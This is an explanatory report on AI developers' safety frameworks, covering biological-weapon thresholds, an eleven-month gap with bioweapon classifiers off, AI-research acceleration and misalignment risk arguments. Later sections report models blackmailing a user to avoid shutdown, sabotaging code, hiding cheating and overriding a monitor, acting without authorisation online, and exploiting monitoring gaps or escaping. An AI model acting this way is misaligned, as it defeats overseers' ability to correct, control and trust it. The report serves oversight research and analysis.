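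If the estimate of 1.4 is about right, the models of mid-2025 gave novices modest help, and Anthropic and OpenAI probably applied the threshold as a precaution before their models were really dangerous. Comparison with Anthropic's own trial also suggests that an advantage of 2.5 on a written plan may shrink considerably in laboratory work, although the two studies measured different things.

That does not make the precaution a mistake. The results appeared in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4, and did not rule out a doubling of success. A company that had waited for them would have left its model without the added safeguards for those months, then had to start new trials on a stronger one. The more serious problem is that a company cannot learn from trials of this size when it is safe to relax its safeguards. If developers want to be able to reverse a decision that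 a model has crossed a threshold, they need to pay for much larger trials and start them before the model's release.

### Eleven months with the classifiers off

Anthropic trains its models partly on feedback from contractors, who hold conversations with a model or rate its answers. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) cites Anthropic's August Risk Report, which put the traffic at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

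The cause was a flag intended for Anthropic's internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so nothing reached the people or systems that review suspicious conversations. Anyone looking for problems later would have had to go back to the raw transcripts. A single setting had disabled the second and third layers together, although the layers are meant to fail separately.

The first layer was weak too. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the relatively unsophisticated attackers CB-1 covers. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, such as a red-teaming role.

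Since 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed looser safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, as the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records, but it required access controls and monitoring in their place. The contractors had the looser safeguards without adequate vetting or monitoring, which appears not to have met Anthropic's own policy.

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent in the affected period and flag harmful biological content. Of the 1,197 transcripts the model rated as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. The search was thorough and its results are fairly reassuring, but it could only find requests that Sonnet 5 recognised as dangerous.

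The trial by Hong and colleagues offers some further reassurance about the first months, because its participants also used mid-2025 models without classifiers and gained little. It is much less relevant to the last months, when Anthropic's models were considerably stronger.

Anthropic closed the gap and, in August, raised its February 2026 rating of the risk from very low to low. The February rating had not taken account of the gap, which had already existed for nine months. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic now considers the biological risk low but not negligible, and that its main worry is that similar gaps may exist elsewhere. That is the right lesson to draw, because the length of time the gap went unnoticed is better evidence of how well Anthropic knew its own systems than the number of harmful transcripts, which is evidence about this one gap.

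The August report disclosed a second, smaller case, in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Mowshowitz concludes from the two incidents that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had avoided them rather than defeated them.

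Bug bounties and automated red-teaming test for ways to get past the classifier, but they would not normally reveal that a whole stream of traffic never reached it. To find such a gap, someone has to list every route by which a person can talk to a model and send a harmless test request down each one to see whether the classifier responds. This test takes little work, and an outside auditor could run it without having to evaluate any biology.

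### The threshold for novel weapons

CB-2, the higher threshold, concerns novel weapons. Since Anthropic rewrote it in May 2026, it has tested whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist throughout a project, from design to use. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. Without the model, the team would have to recruit from the hundreds of such specialists worldwide. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model to what it could have done with the best AI models of 2023.

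This wording is more precise than CB-1's, and the baseline is fixed, as it is in Google's framework. But Mowshowitz objects that the revision covers only one way a model could help produce a novel weapon, which is by replacing scarce experts. A model might instead speed up many ordinary steps, or solve one technical problem that had held a team back. Mowshowitz also expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. The rewrite came two weeks before the launch of Fable 5, which is consistent with that suspicion but does not prove it.

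Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also tried to quantify the danger. For each potential attacker, it estimated a 1 to 10 percent chance of a serious attempt, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon or release it by accident. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for a single attacker. Anthropic's overall range, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher, which is what about ten such attackers would produce.

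Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low, especially the chance of accidental release, and points out that the chance of success must depend on how much AI helps. The last objection matters most for a threshold, because if a model raised the chance of success from 1 percent to 10 percent, the total risk would rise tenfold even if nothing else changed. Anthropic estimates that a 1 percent annual chance of an event like COVID-19 implies hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, so even the risk at the top of its range, about 0.2 percent a year, would imply tens of billions.

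In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model's *System Card* (2026) says the company held this judgement "with some uncertainty", and that the public version would keep the biological safeguards Anthropic had deployed with Fable 5. By then Anthropic was no longer applying CB-1 as a precaution, and said outright that the model had the ability.

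It reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's description of an exercise in which teams used the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days. The corresponding estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

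If a working day is eight hours, Mythos 5.2 made the teams more than seven times faster, not far from the tenfold acceleration that Mowshowitz named in August as a cause for concern. The case that the model is still below the threshold depends on the quality of the reports. No report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered, so it cannot yet replace a leading specialist. However, the teams had significant problems with the software around the model, and a group with better tools might have got more out of it.

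Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross the threshold, but doubts that this method will give advance warning of a model that does. Results have improved a little with each model, and someone may suddenly find a way around the remaining weaknesses. Mowshowitz also wants to know what result would have counted as crossing it. Anthropic could answer by publishing a feasibility score before it tests the next model, and saying what it will do if a team exceeds that score.

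## The automated AI research threshold, redefined and then met

The automated research threshold mostly concerns what the developer does with a model, unlike the biological weapons thresholds, which concern what outsiders might do with it. Anthropic last rewrote its research threshold in July 2026. On 10 November it disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold.

### Why developers track the speed of research

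Anthropic gave two reasons when it added this threshold in October 2024. AI that significantly advances AI development could produce new risks faster than the company could evaluate and address them. Such AI might also be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. The current policy mentions energy, robotics and weapons development, where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, because that is easier to assess and because faster AI research could bring on the other threats very quickly.

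The danger is therefore indirect. Faster research harms nobody by itself, but most other safeguards take time to build and test. For example, the laboratory trial with 153 novices began in June 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. If models had been improving twice as fast, those results would have been twice as out of date when they appeared.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raises the separate concern that people might lose control of AI. It describes a trend towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Anthropic says this is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for and might increase the risk of losing control. By then, AI systems might also be doing much of the research behind a developer's risk assessments. In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic therefore asks developers to consider whether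 their models have manipulated the key evidence.

### Three definitions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all ask whether AI could replace researchers and whether it has sped up progress, but they set very different thresholds.

| Company | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Doubles the pace of progress, in fact or in expectation | Carry out the company's own safety plan and report on it |
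| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | A superhuman research agent | Five times the 2024 pace for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, version 3.1 | Could do all the work of any team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | People have used it to go substantially beyond historical rates | Safety case; security level 3 for acceleration, 4 for replacement |

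OpenAI's lower level, High, requires only stronger security. Anthropic had a lower level too, but dropped it in 2026.

Anthropic's test of speed is the easiest of the three to interpret, since Google gives no number and OpenAI's fivefold pace is so fast that a company might reach it only after losing the chance to respond. But OpenAI makes a much stronger promise about what it will do at its threshold, and a company has more reason to set a high threshold if it promises to halt there than if it promises mainly to report.

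### What a doubling means

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as making two years' worth of normal progress in one. In its example, computing power grows 3-fold in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together give a 9-fold effective scale-up. Two such years multiply to about 81-fold, so a company going at double speed would achieve about 81-fold in a single year, rather than 18-fold.

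By the same arithmetic, if OpenAI's fivefold pace lasted a whole year, it would produce five normal years of progress, or a scale-up of about 59,000-fold (9⁵).

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. Suppose researchers get twice as much done and algorithms therefore improve twice as fast, gaining 9-fold in efficiency in a year instead of 3-fold. If computing power still grows 3-fold, the total gain is 27-fold, which equals a year and a half of normal progress and is well short of the 81-fold threshold. Reaching 81-fold with the same growth in computing power would require a 27-fold improvement in algorithms, which normally takes three years. Doubling productivity may not even double the pace of algorithmic improvement, because researchers may still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

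*When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Yet according to Zinner, Anthropic estimated from its leading indicators in August 2026 that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. The comparison is rough because lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but it suggests that a developer can automate much of its engineering before the overall pace of progress doubles.

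### From the first wording to version 3.4

The 2024 threshold covered AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work and one for AI that could dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling. It did this to clarify which abilities needed safeguards beyond ASL-3, and it described each level's safeguards in more detail. Two months later it explained that the main danger at the first level was sabotage by AI systems working inside the company, not theft of the model weights.

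In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced both levels with a single threshold as part of the general rewrite. At the time, the company was finding it hard to show that its models were below the entry level.

Version 3.1 followed in April and changed how Anthropic would decide whether it had met the threshold. Anthropic called the revisions "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged making some substantive changes to this part to better reflect what it had meant.

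In July, Anthropic specified in version 3.4 that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they sped up research dramatically compared with a world without them but the overall pace of progress stayed constant or fell. It reasoned that if other factors were slowing research as much as AI was speeding it up, there could be a strong case for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

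Under the current wording, the speed test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in its models' overall capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

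### When the pace stays constant

The July rule leaves out AI speedups that only offset a slowdown from another cause. Suppose a chip shortage would cut a company's yearly progress from 9-fold to 3-fold without AI tools. That is half the normal rate, since two successive 3-fold gains make a 9-fold gain. If AI tools then double the company's speed, progress returns to 9-fold. AI is now responsible for half of the company's progress, but the threshold is not met because the pace is the same as before.

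This rule makes sense because regulators, other companies and the people who build safeguards have to keep up with the actual pace, and that hasn't changed. The actual pace is also easier to measure than a hypothetical pace without AI tools, about which a company could argue either way.

But if the shortage ends and the tools still double the company's speed, progress jumps from 9-fold to 81-fold a year. The company would go from an ordinary pace to the full threshold with little warning and no improvement in its AI. Anthropic can partly avoid this because its definition includes a doubling that it expects, so it should declare the threshold met if it sees the shortage ending. This depends on Anthropic forecasting the end of the shortage correctly.

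The rule also doesn't address human control over the research. If AI systems do half of a company's research, they have the same opportunities to interfere with it whether or not research overall is speeding up. Anthropic covers that danger under its separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. That division seems reasonable, but it makes staying below the research threshold weak evidence that people are still in charge of the research. It would be useful for a company to publish its estimate of AI's contribution alongside the overall pace of research.

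### The filings of October and November 2026

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. In it, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. Zinner compared the threshold passage in that filing with two later versions. On 2 November Anthropic added that it had failed to notice such an acceleration in time in the past. By then it was also telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

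Three days later METR, which considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, published a separate study of the company's research speed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This is close to the threshold but does not establish whether Anthropic had crossed it, because the policy compares the current pace with progress made without significant help from AI, and AI may already have been helping a year earlier.

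Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It said in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. The company promised to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration.

The next day Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the passage Zinner quotes, Anthropic said it had now determined that it met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." and not on what it had observed from current models. It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications".

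As Zinner points out, the two documents do not contradict each other, since the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go. The policy allows this kind of finding because it includes an expected doubling. This is sensible because a model's test scores show faster progress only after the research behind the model is finished, so a company that waited for the scores would decide too late.

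Outsiders cannot check the forecast, though. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. The redacted material included forecasts for future models.

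Zinner, writing on 12 November, found no separate announcement of the disclosure in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A reader who followed only the safety documents would have concluded from the system card that the threshold had not yet been met. A company selling shares faces greater legal liability for misleading investors about important facts than for misleading statements in a voluntary safety policy. This may explain why Anthropic revised the passage twice in about two weeks.

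The July revision excluded a case that might have counted towards the threshold, but Anthropic declared the threshold met anyway, so the revision does not look like an attempt to avoid that finding. Williams and Freund had argued that the old policy discouraged such declarations by making them burdensome. Under version 3 a declaration is much less burdensome, and Anthropic made one based on a forecast. This is only one case, but it fits their argument.

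### What the policy requires now

When Anthropic meets the threshold, it has to pursue its own plan of security projects, record-keeping, alignment tests, red teaming and Risk Reports, but it does not have to stop or slow its research. It had started on most of this plan before November. But three weeks before the filing, it had retired its only dated alignment goal. That left alignment as the part of the plan with no deadline, even though alignment matters more as models do more of the research.

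The stronger obligations apply only to a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has itself crossed the threshold. In November Anthropic concluded that the company had crossed it, based on models that were unfinished or did not yet exist. On a literal reading, therefore, the finding does not by itself guarantee an external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can still ask for one. Anthropic could remove the doubt by treating the next Risk Report, due by the end of February 2027, as if it covered a highly capable model.

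The pledge to delay if Anthropic is clearly in the lead is broader, because it also applies when the company "will imminently develop" such a model. The November finding may satisfy that part of the condition, but it is unlikely to satisfy the other part, which requires clear evidence that no competitor is close. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement, which it would be unlikely to say if it thought they were far behind.

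Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. This gives outsiders some protection against misuse, but it doesn't directly address the danger behind this threshold, which comes from using models inside the company, where an unreleased model can still help build the next one. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has started working with are more relevant because they have employee-like access and might notice if people stopped understanding the research.

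The Trust's power over the company also matters here, because Anthropic itself decides whether it has met a threshold. According to the cover pages of the second amendment, the Trust would generally elect a majority of the board after the share sale. The founders would hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and regards it as a good governance body but not one focused on AI safety.

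### The statement on the eve of the share sale

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, of using safety branding to appeal to investors, staff and the public while weakening its pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

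The signatories include people who seldom agree about AI. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Such a broad coalition makes the accusation of hypocrisy more striking, but signatories who want AI built faster are unlikely to agree with those who want it stopped about what Anthropic should do instead.

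Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement directly, but Amodei defends the company's strategy in general terms in his November essay. He writes that the "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and putting pressure on competitors to copy them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He admits that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

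That admission supports much of the charge about racing, as does Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, in which he describes recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan. The remaining disagreement is over whether Anthropic's influence on other companies makes up for the acceleration it causes. Rivals copied its safety framework, which is evidence for Amodei's view, but Anthropic and several of those rivals have since weakened their promises to pause.

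The signatories' complaint about weakened pledges is accurate, but their word "quietly" is unfair to the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The word describes the November finding much better.

On regulation, the critics could point to a draft federal bill that leaked in October after Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, that policymakers had asked to see the company's published proposals in the form of a bill. He says the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the ideas on pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become legislation. Mowshowitz was not persuaded and thought even the compromise Anthropic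 was offering would be unacceptable.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

Pacing had support among the companies' staff before their leaders took it up. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, according to the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) keeps in *Pacing the Frontier*. They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it.

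In September Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside companies, joint work by industry and democratic governments to govern the pace of AI, and cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. His November essay outlined legislation based on these ideas, including speed limits. In October Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow its research alone. The outline fits that reading, since a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

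A speed limit needs a measure of speed that every company accepts. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p* to each successive piece of a text, its perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve, whereas many benchmarks stop being informative once models solve nearly all the questions.

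However, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within a limit on perplexity while its models became more dangerous. Such a limit might push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could also train a model to predict text less well without losing its useful abilities. Perplexity may still be a useful early signal, particularly for models that have had little further training. Anthropic's threshold has the same underlying problem, because it depends on doubling the growth of "aggregate capabilities" and the policy does not say how to add them up. Combining several measures would make a limit harder to game, but rival companies would then have to agree on how to weight them.

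## Misalignment risk and the use of alignment research as evidence

The harm from misalignment would come from the model's own conduct, so a developer has to judge what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Two models with the same abilities pose very different risks if one tends to deceive its overseers and the other doesn't. With misuse, the user supplies the bad intention, so a capable model becomes dangerous as soon as someone who wants to build a biological weapon, for example, can get help from it.

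A system meets Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings once it has enough trust and access to make catastrophic sabotage plausible, whatever its tendencies. Anthropic says that a developer can at first base its safety argument mainly on the system's limited abilities. Once the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably also need restrictions, monitoring, and evidence that the system does not tend to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

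A model's tendencies are harder to test than its abilities. To find out whether a model can exploit a software flaw, testers can tell it to try, give it good tools and count its best attempt. Telling a model to sabotage its developer does not reveal whether it would do so unasked, so testers have to create an opportunity, leave the model to act, and hope it behaves as it would in real work. Sabotage in such a test is informative, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence if the model detected that it was being watched.

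### Training, evidence and the constitution

Developers use alignment research in their frameworks in two ways. Training that shapes a model's conduct is a safeguard because it makes the model less likely to attempt harm. Studies of the trained model's behavior are evidence the developer uses to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For Claude, both the training and the studies start from the constitution.

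Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority on them. The scaling policy governs the company itself, including what it must assess and publish. The Risk Report connects the two documents by using the constitution in its definition of misalignment. Under that definition, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the constitution. Honest mistakes don't count. Mowshowitz likes this definition but points out that breaking a law or departing from the constitution can sometimes be justified. Anthropic also writes the constitution, so it controls part of the standard by which it judges its own models, although critics can appeal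 to the other three grounds, which don't depend on the constitution.

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight, generally even over its other ethical aims, because training may have left it with flawed values. This is a sensible backup, but Anthropic instils it through the same training, so one failure could compromise both Claude's values and the backup. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution and promises to be open about the differences.

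Researchers look for those differences in several ways. Behavioural audits put a model in a realistic situation and record what it does. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which frontier models, working as autonomous agents, sabotaged code and assisted fraud. In similar tests a year earlier, models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings and may reveal reasoning that the model doesn't write out. Researchers also misalign models on purpose to learn how far bad behaviour spreads and whether their tests would catch it.

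The August Risk Report includes an unfinished experiment in which Anthropic deliberately misaligned an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by turning it into a reward seeker, a model that tries to get the highest score on its current task. According to Mowshowitz, the model cheated more often when a task involved a score or a grader, including in ways it had not practised. When testers warned that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide its cheating or override its monitor. It cheated much less when they presented the task as a test of whether it would cheat, but the same framing barely changed the original model's behaviour. The reward seeker still looked well aligned when nothing suggested a score.

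The damage did not spread to everything the model did, which is reassuring. But an audit could have passed this model if it had no visible grader or the auditors announced what they were looking for.

### From sabotage reports to Risk Reports

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed in summer 2025. They judged the risk that these models would act autonomously in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. The report was practice for the written case about misaligned goals that Anthropic's older policy could require. An internal team and METR each reviewed the work, with access to the passages redacted from the public version.

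*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by one of the pilot's authors, describes the pilot as the first document from a frontier developer that could reasonably count as a safety case for loss of control. The pilot uses the word "sabotage" to narrow its subject. A model that flatters its users is also misaligned, but finding and fixing flattery requires different tests and safeguards.

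When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. To rule out that a model had reached the entry-level research threshold, Anthropic had to rely on assessments it called "more subjective than we would like". Writing the report whether or not a model had reached the threshold meant that less depended on those assessments. The first of these reports, on Opus 4.6, appeared on 10 February 2026. Version 3 of the policy introduced Risk Reports later that month, and the February Risk Report kept sabotage as its first threat model.

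In April Anthropic described the risk with Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). As Mowshowitz notes, these words have no strict definition, so the direction of the change is more informative than the label.

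The argument behind the rating also changed. In February, the first claim was about what Anthropic expected from experience with earlier models, and the second was about what its alignment assessment had found. By August, both were part of the third claim, and the argument began with what models cannot hide.

### How the August argument fits together

The argument concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that is slightly more capable overall, which Anthropic does not plan to release. It covers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could deliberately do poor safety research or sabotage particular projects. It could plant flaws in code or training data to help later misaligned models. It could copy itself out of the company or keep running undetected inside it. It could also interfere with other AI developers or with major governments.

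*making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lays out how Anthropic breaks down the risk from these pathways. For each type of misalignment, the risk is

risk = *p* × *h* × *u*

where *p* is the probability that this type exists, *h* is the harm to expect if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. It is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if its triggers are narrow enough for testers to miss.

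| Type of misalignment | Probability (*p*) | Harm (*h*) | Fraction unprevented (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if someone can measure the terms. Anthropic rates them in words, but the breakdown still helps critics find the weak points. Since Anthropic accepts that known misalignment exists, it has to show that the harm is small and that safeguards would catch most of it. For pervasive misalignment, it sets no limit on the harm, so its argument depends almost entirely on the probability being very low.

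The estimates can also all be wrong for the same reason. If one mistaken belief about the models led Anthropic to put each of the three factors at a third of its true value, the risk would be 27 times what Anthropic estimated.

### The eight claims

In Claim 1, the most important, Anthropic says its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. In tests, the models were poor at complex reasoning without writing it down, at leaving revealing thoughts out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at acting only at chosen moments. The later claims often treat the lack of observed sabotage as evidence that there is none, which works only if Anthropic would probably have seen any sabotage that occurred.

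Suppose Anthropic's checks would catch 90 percent of dangerously misaligned models and never flag a safe one. Finding nothing would then reduce the odds of misalignment to a tenth of their earlier level. If models could evade the checks so often that only 20 percent were caught, finding nothing would reduce the odds only to four-fifths. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

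Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence comes from tests, which a covert model might recognise as tests. The Risk Report discloses that Anthropic exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. That could teach a model to write acceptable reasoning while concealing what drives its actions, and so weaken the evidence for Claim 1.

Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but attributes this to the models trying too hard to complete the task, and says it has found no sign of covert aims. It makes an exception for sandbagging, which is inherently hard to detect. Claim 2 is about known behaviour, so it was a serious omission that Anthropic published the report before reviewing the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 acted without authorisation on the live internet during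 a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, combines four arguments:

- earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no such misalignment, which makes it unlikely in these ones;
- models that researchers misaligned deliberately behaved badly in obvious ways, which makes accidental and hidden misalignment somewhat unlikely;
- problems with the training process would probably have appeared during training, so it is somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden misalignment;
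- the alignment assessment found nothing of the kind, which again makes it unlikely.

Four moderate arguments can support a strong conclusion if they are independent, but the arguments from earlier models and from the assessment both assume that Anthropic would have noticed, so both would fail if Claim 1 did. Anthropic also became less confident in the second argument after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The LessWrong post calls that argument weak but accepts the overall claim. Mowshowitz accepts it too, mainly because he thinks pervasive misalignment would be hard to miss.

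Anthropic is less confident in Claim 4, that the expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low. It uses weaker versions of the same four arguments, and adds that causing a catastrophe would require a model to get many steps right, which current models cannot do. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true but finds the arguments weak. A model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or that it has enough power to gain a lot, could trigger the misalignment. Such misalignment might be more dangerous than the pervasive kind, because it would appear when the model had most to gain. Anthropic lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

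Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from both known and context-dependent misalignment. For most harm that could still be reversed by Anthropic, the company argues that a model would have to make many attempts, some of them where monitoring could see them, and that Anthropic would detect at least one and respond. If monitoring catches each attempt with probability *q*, the chance of catching at least one of *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Monitoring that catches only 5 percent of attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 60.

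This formula assumes that each attempt is equally likely to be caught. Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring, and a model that acted only in those gaps might never be detected. Claim 5 therefore also depends on Claim 1. On irreversible harm, Anthropic argues that if a model escaped or kept running in secret, the company would probably catch it before it did serious damage. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably prevent an escape. Anthropic considers customers' use of its models less risky than its own, because customers use them on a smaller scale and more conservatively.

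The last three claims are more modest or cover what the others leave out. Claim 6 is only that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz disagrees even with that, because if Anthropic had missed something so widespread, it would probably not have prepared for it. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are enough, largely because Anthropic could think of no others. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, since it would be hard to hide and few people would want a catastrophe. But Mowshowitz points out that somebody could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause far more damage than they intended.

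Anthropic said these arguments probably still supported a rating of very low, but chose low because its uncertainty had increased. Under Claim 8, one part of the risk is already low, so it is hard to see how the total could have been lower. Mowshowitz would lean towards medium. A rating of low seems defensible for current models, but more because they still struggle to carry out long, covert plans than because anyone has shown they would never attempt one.

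Anthropic also lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz expects such jumps, because a model able to predict that sabotage would fail has no reason to try it until it might succeed. The model could gain the ability to sabotage long before using it, so a clean record in the meantime would be weak evidence of how it would behave later.

### How far alignment training carries over

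In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Anthropic compared ways of training older Claude models to behave better. Training on cases similar to a test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on separate automated audits. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. If a developer trains on its test cases, the test results are therefore weaker evidence that the model is safe.

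Other methods generalised much further. Training a model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably also helped, although this material looked nothing like the tests. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others worked best.

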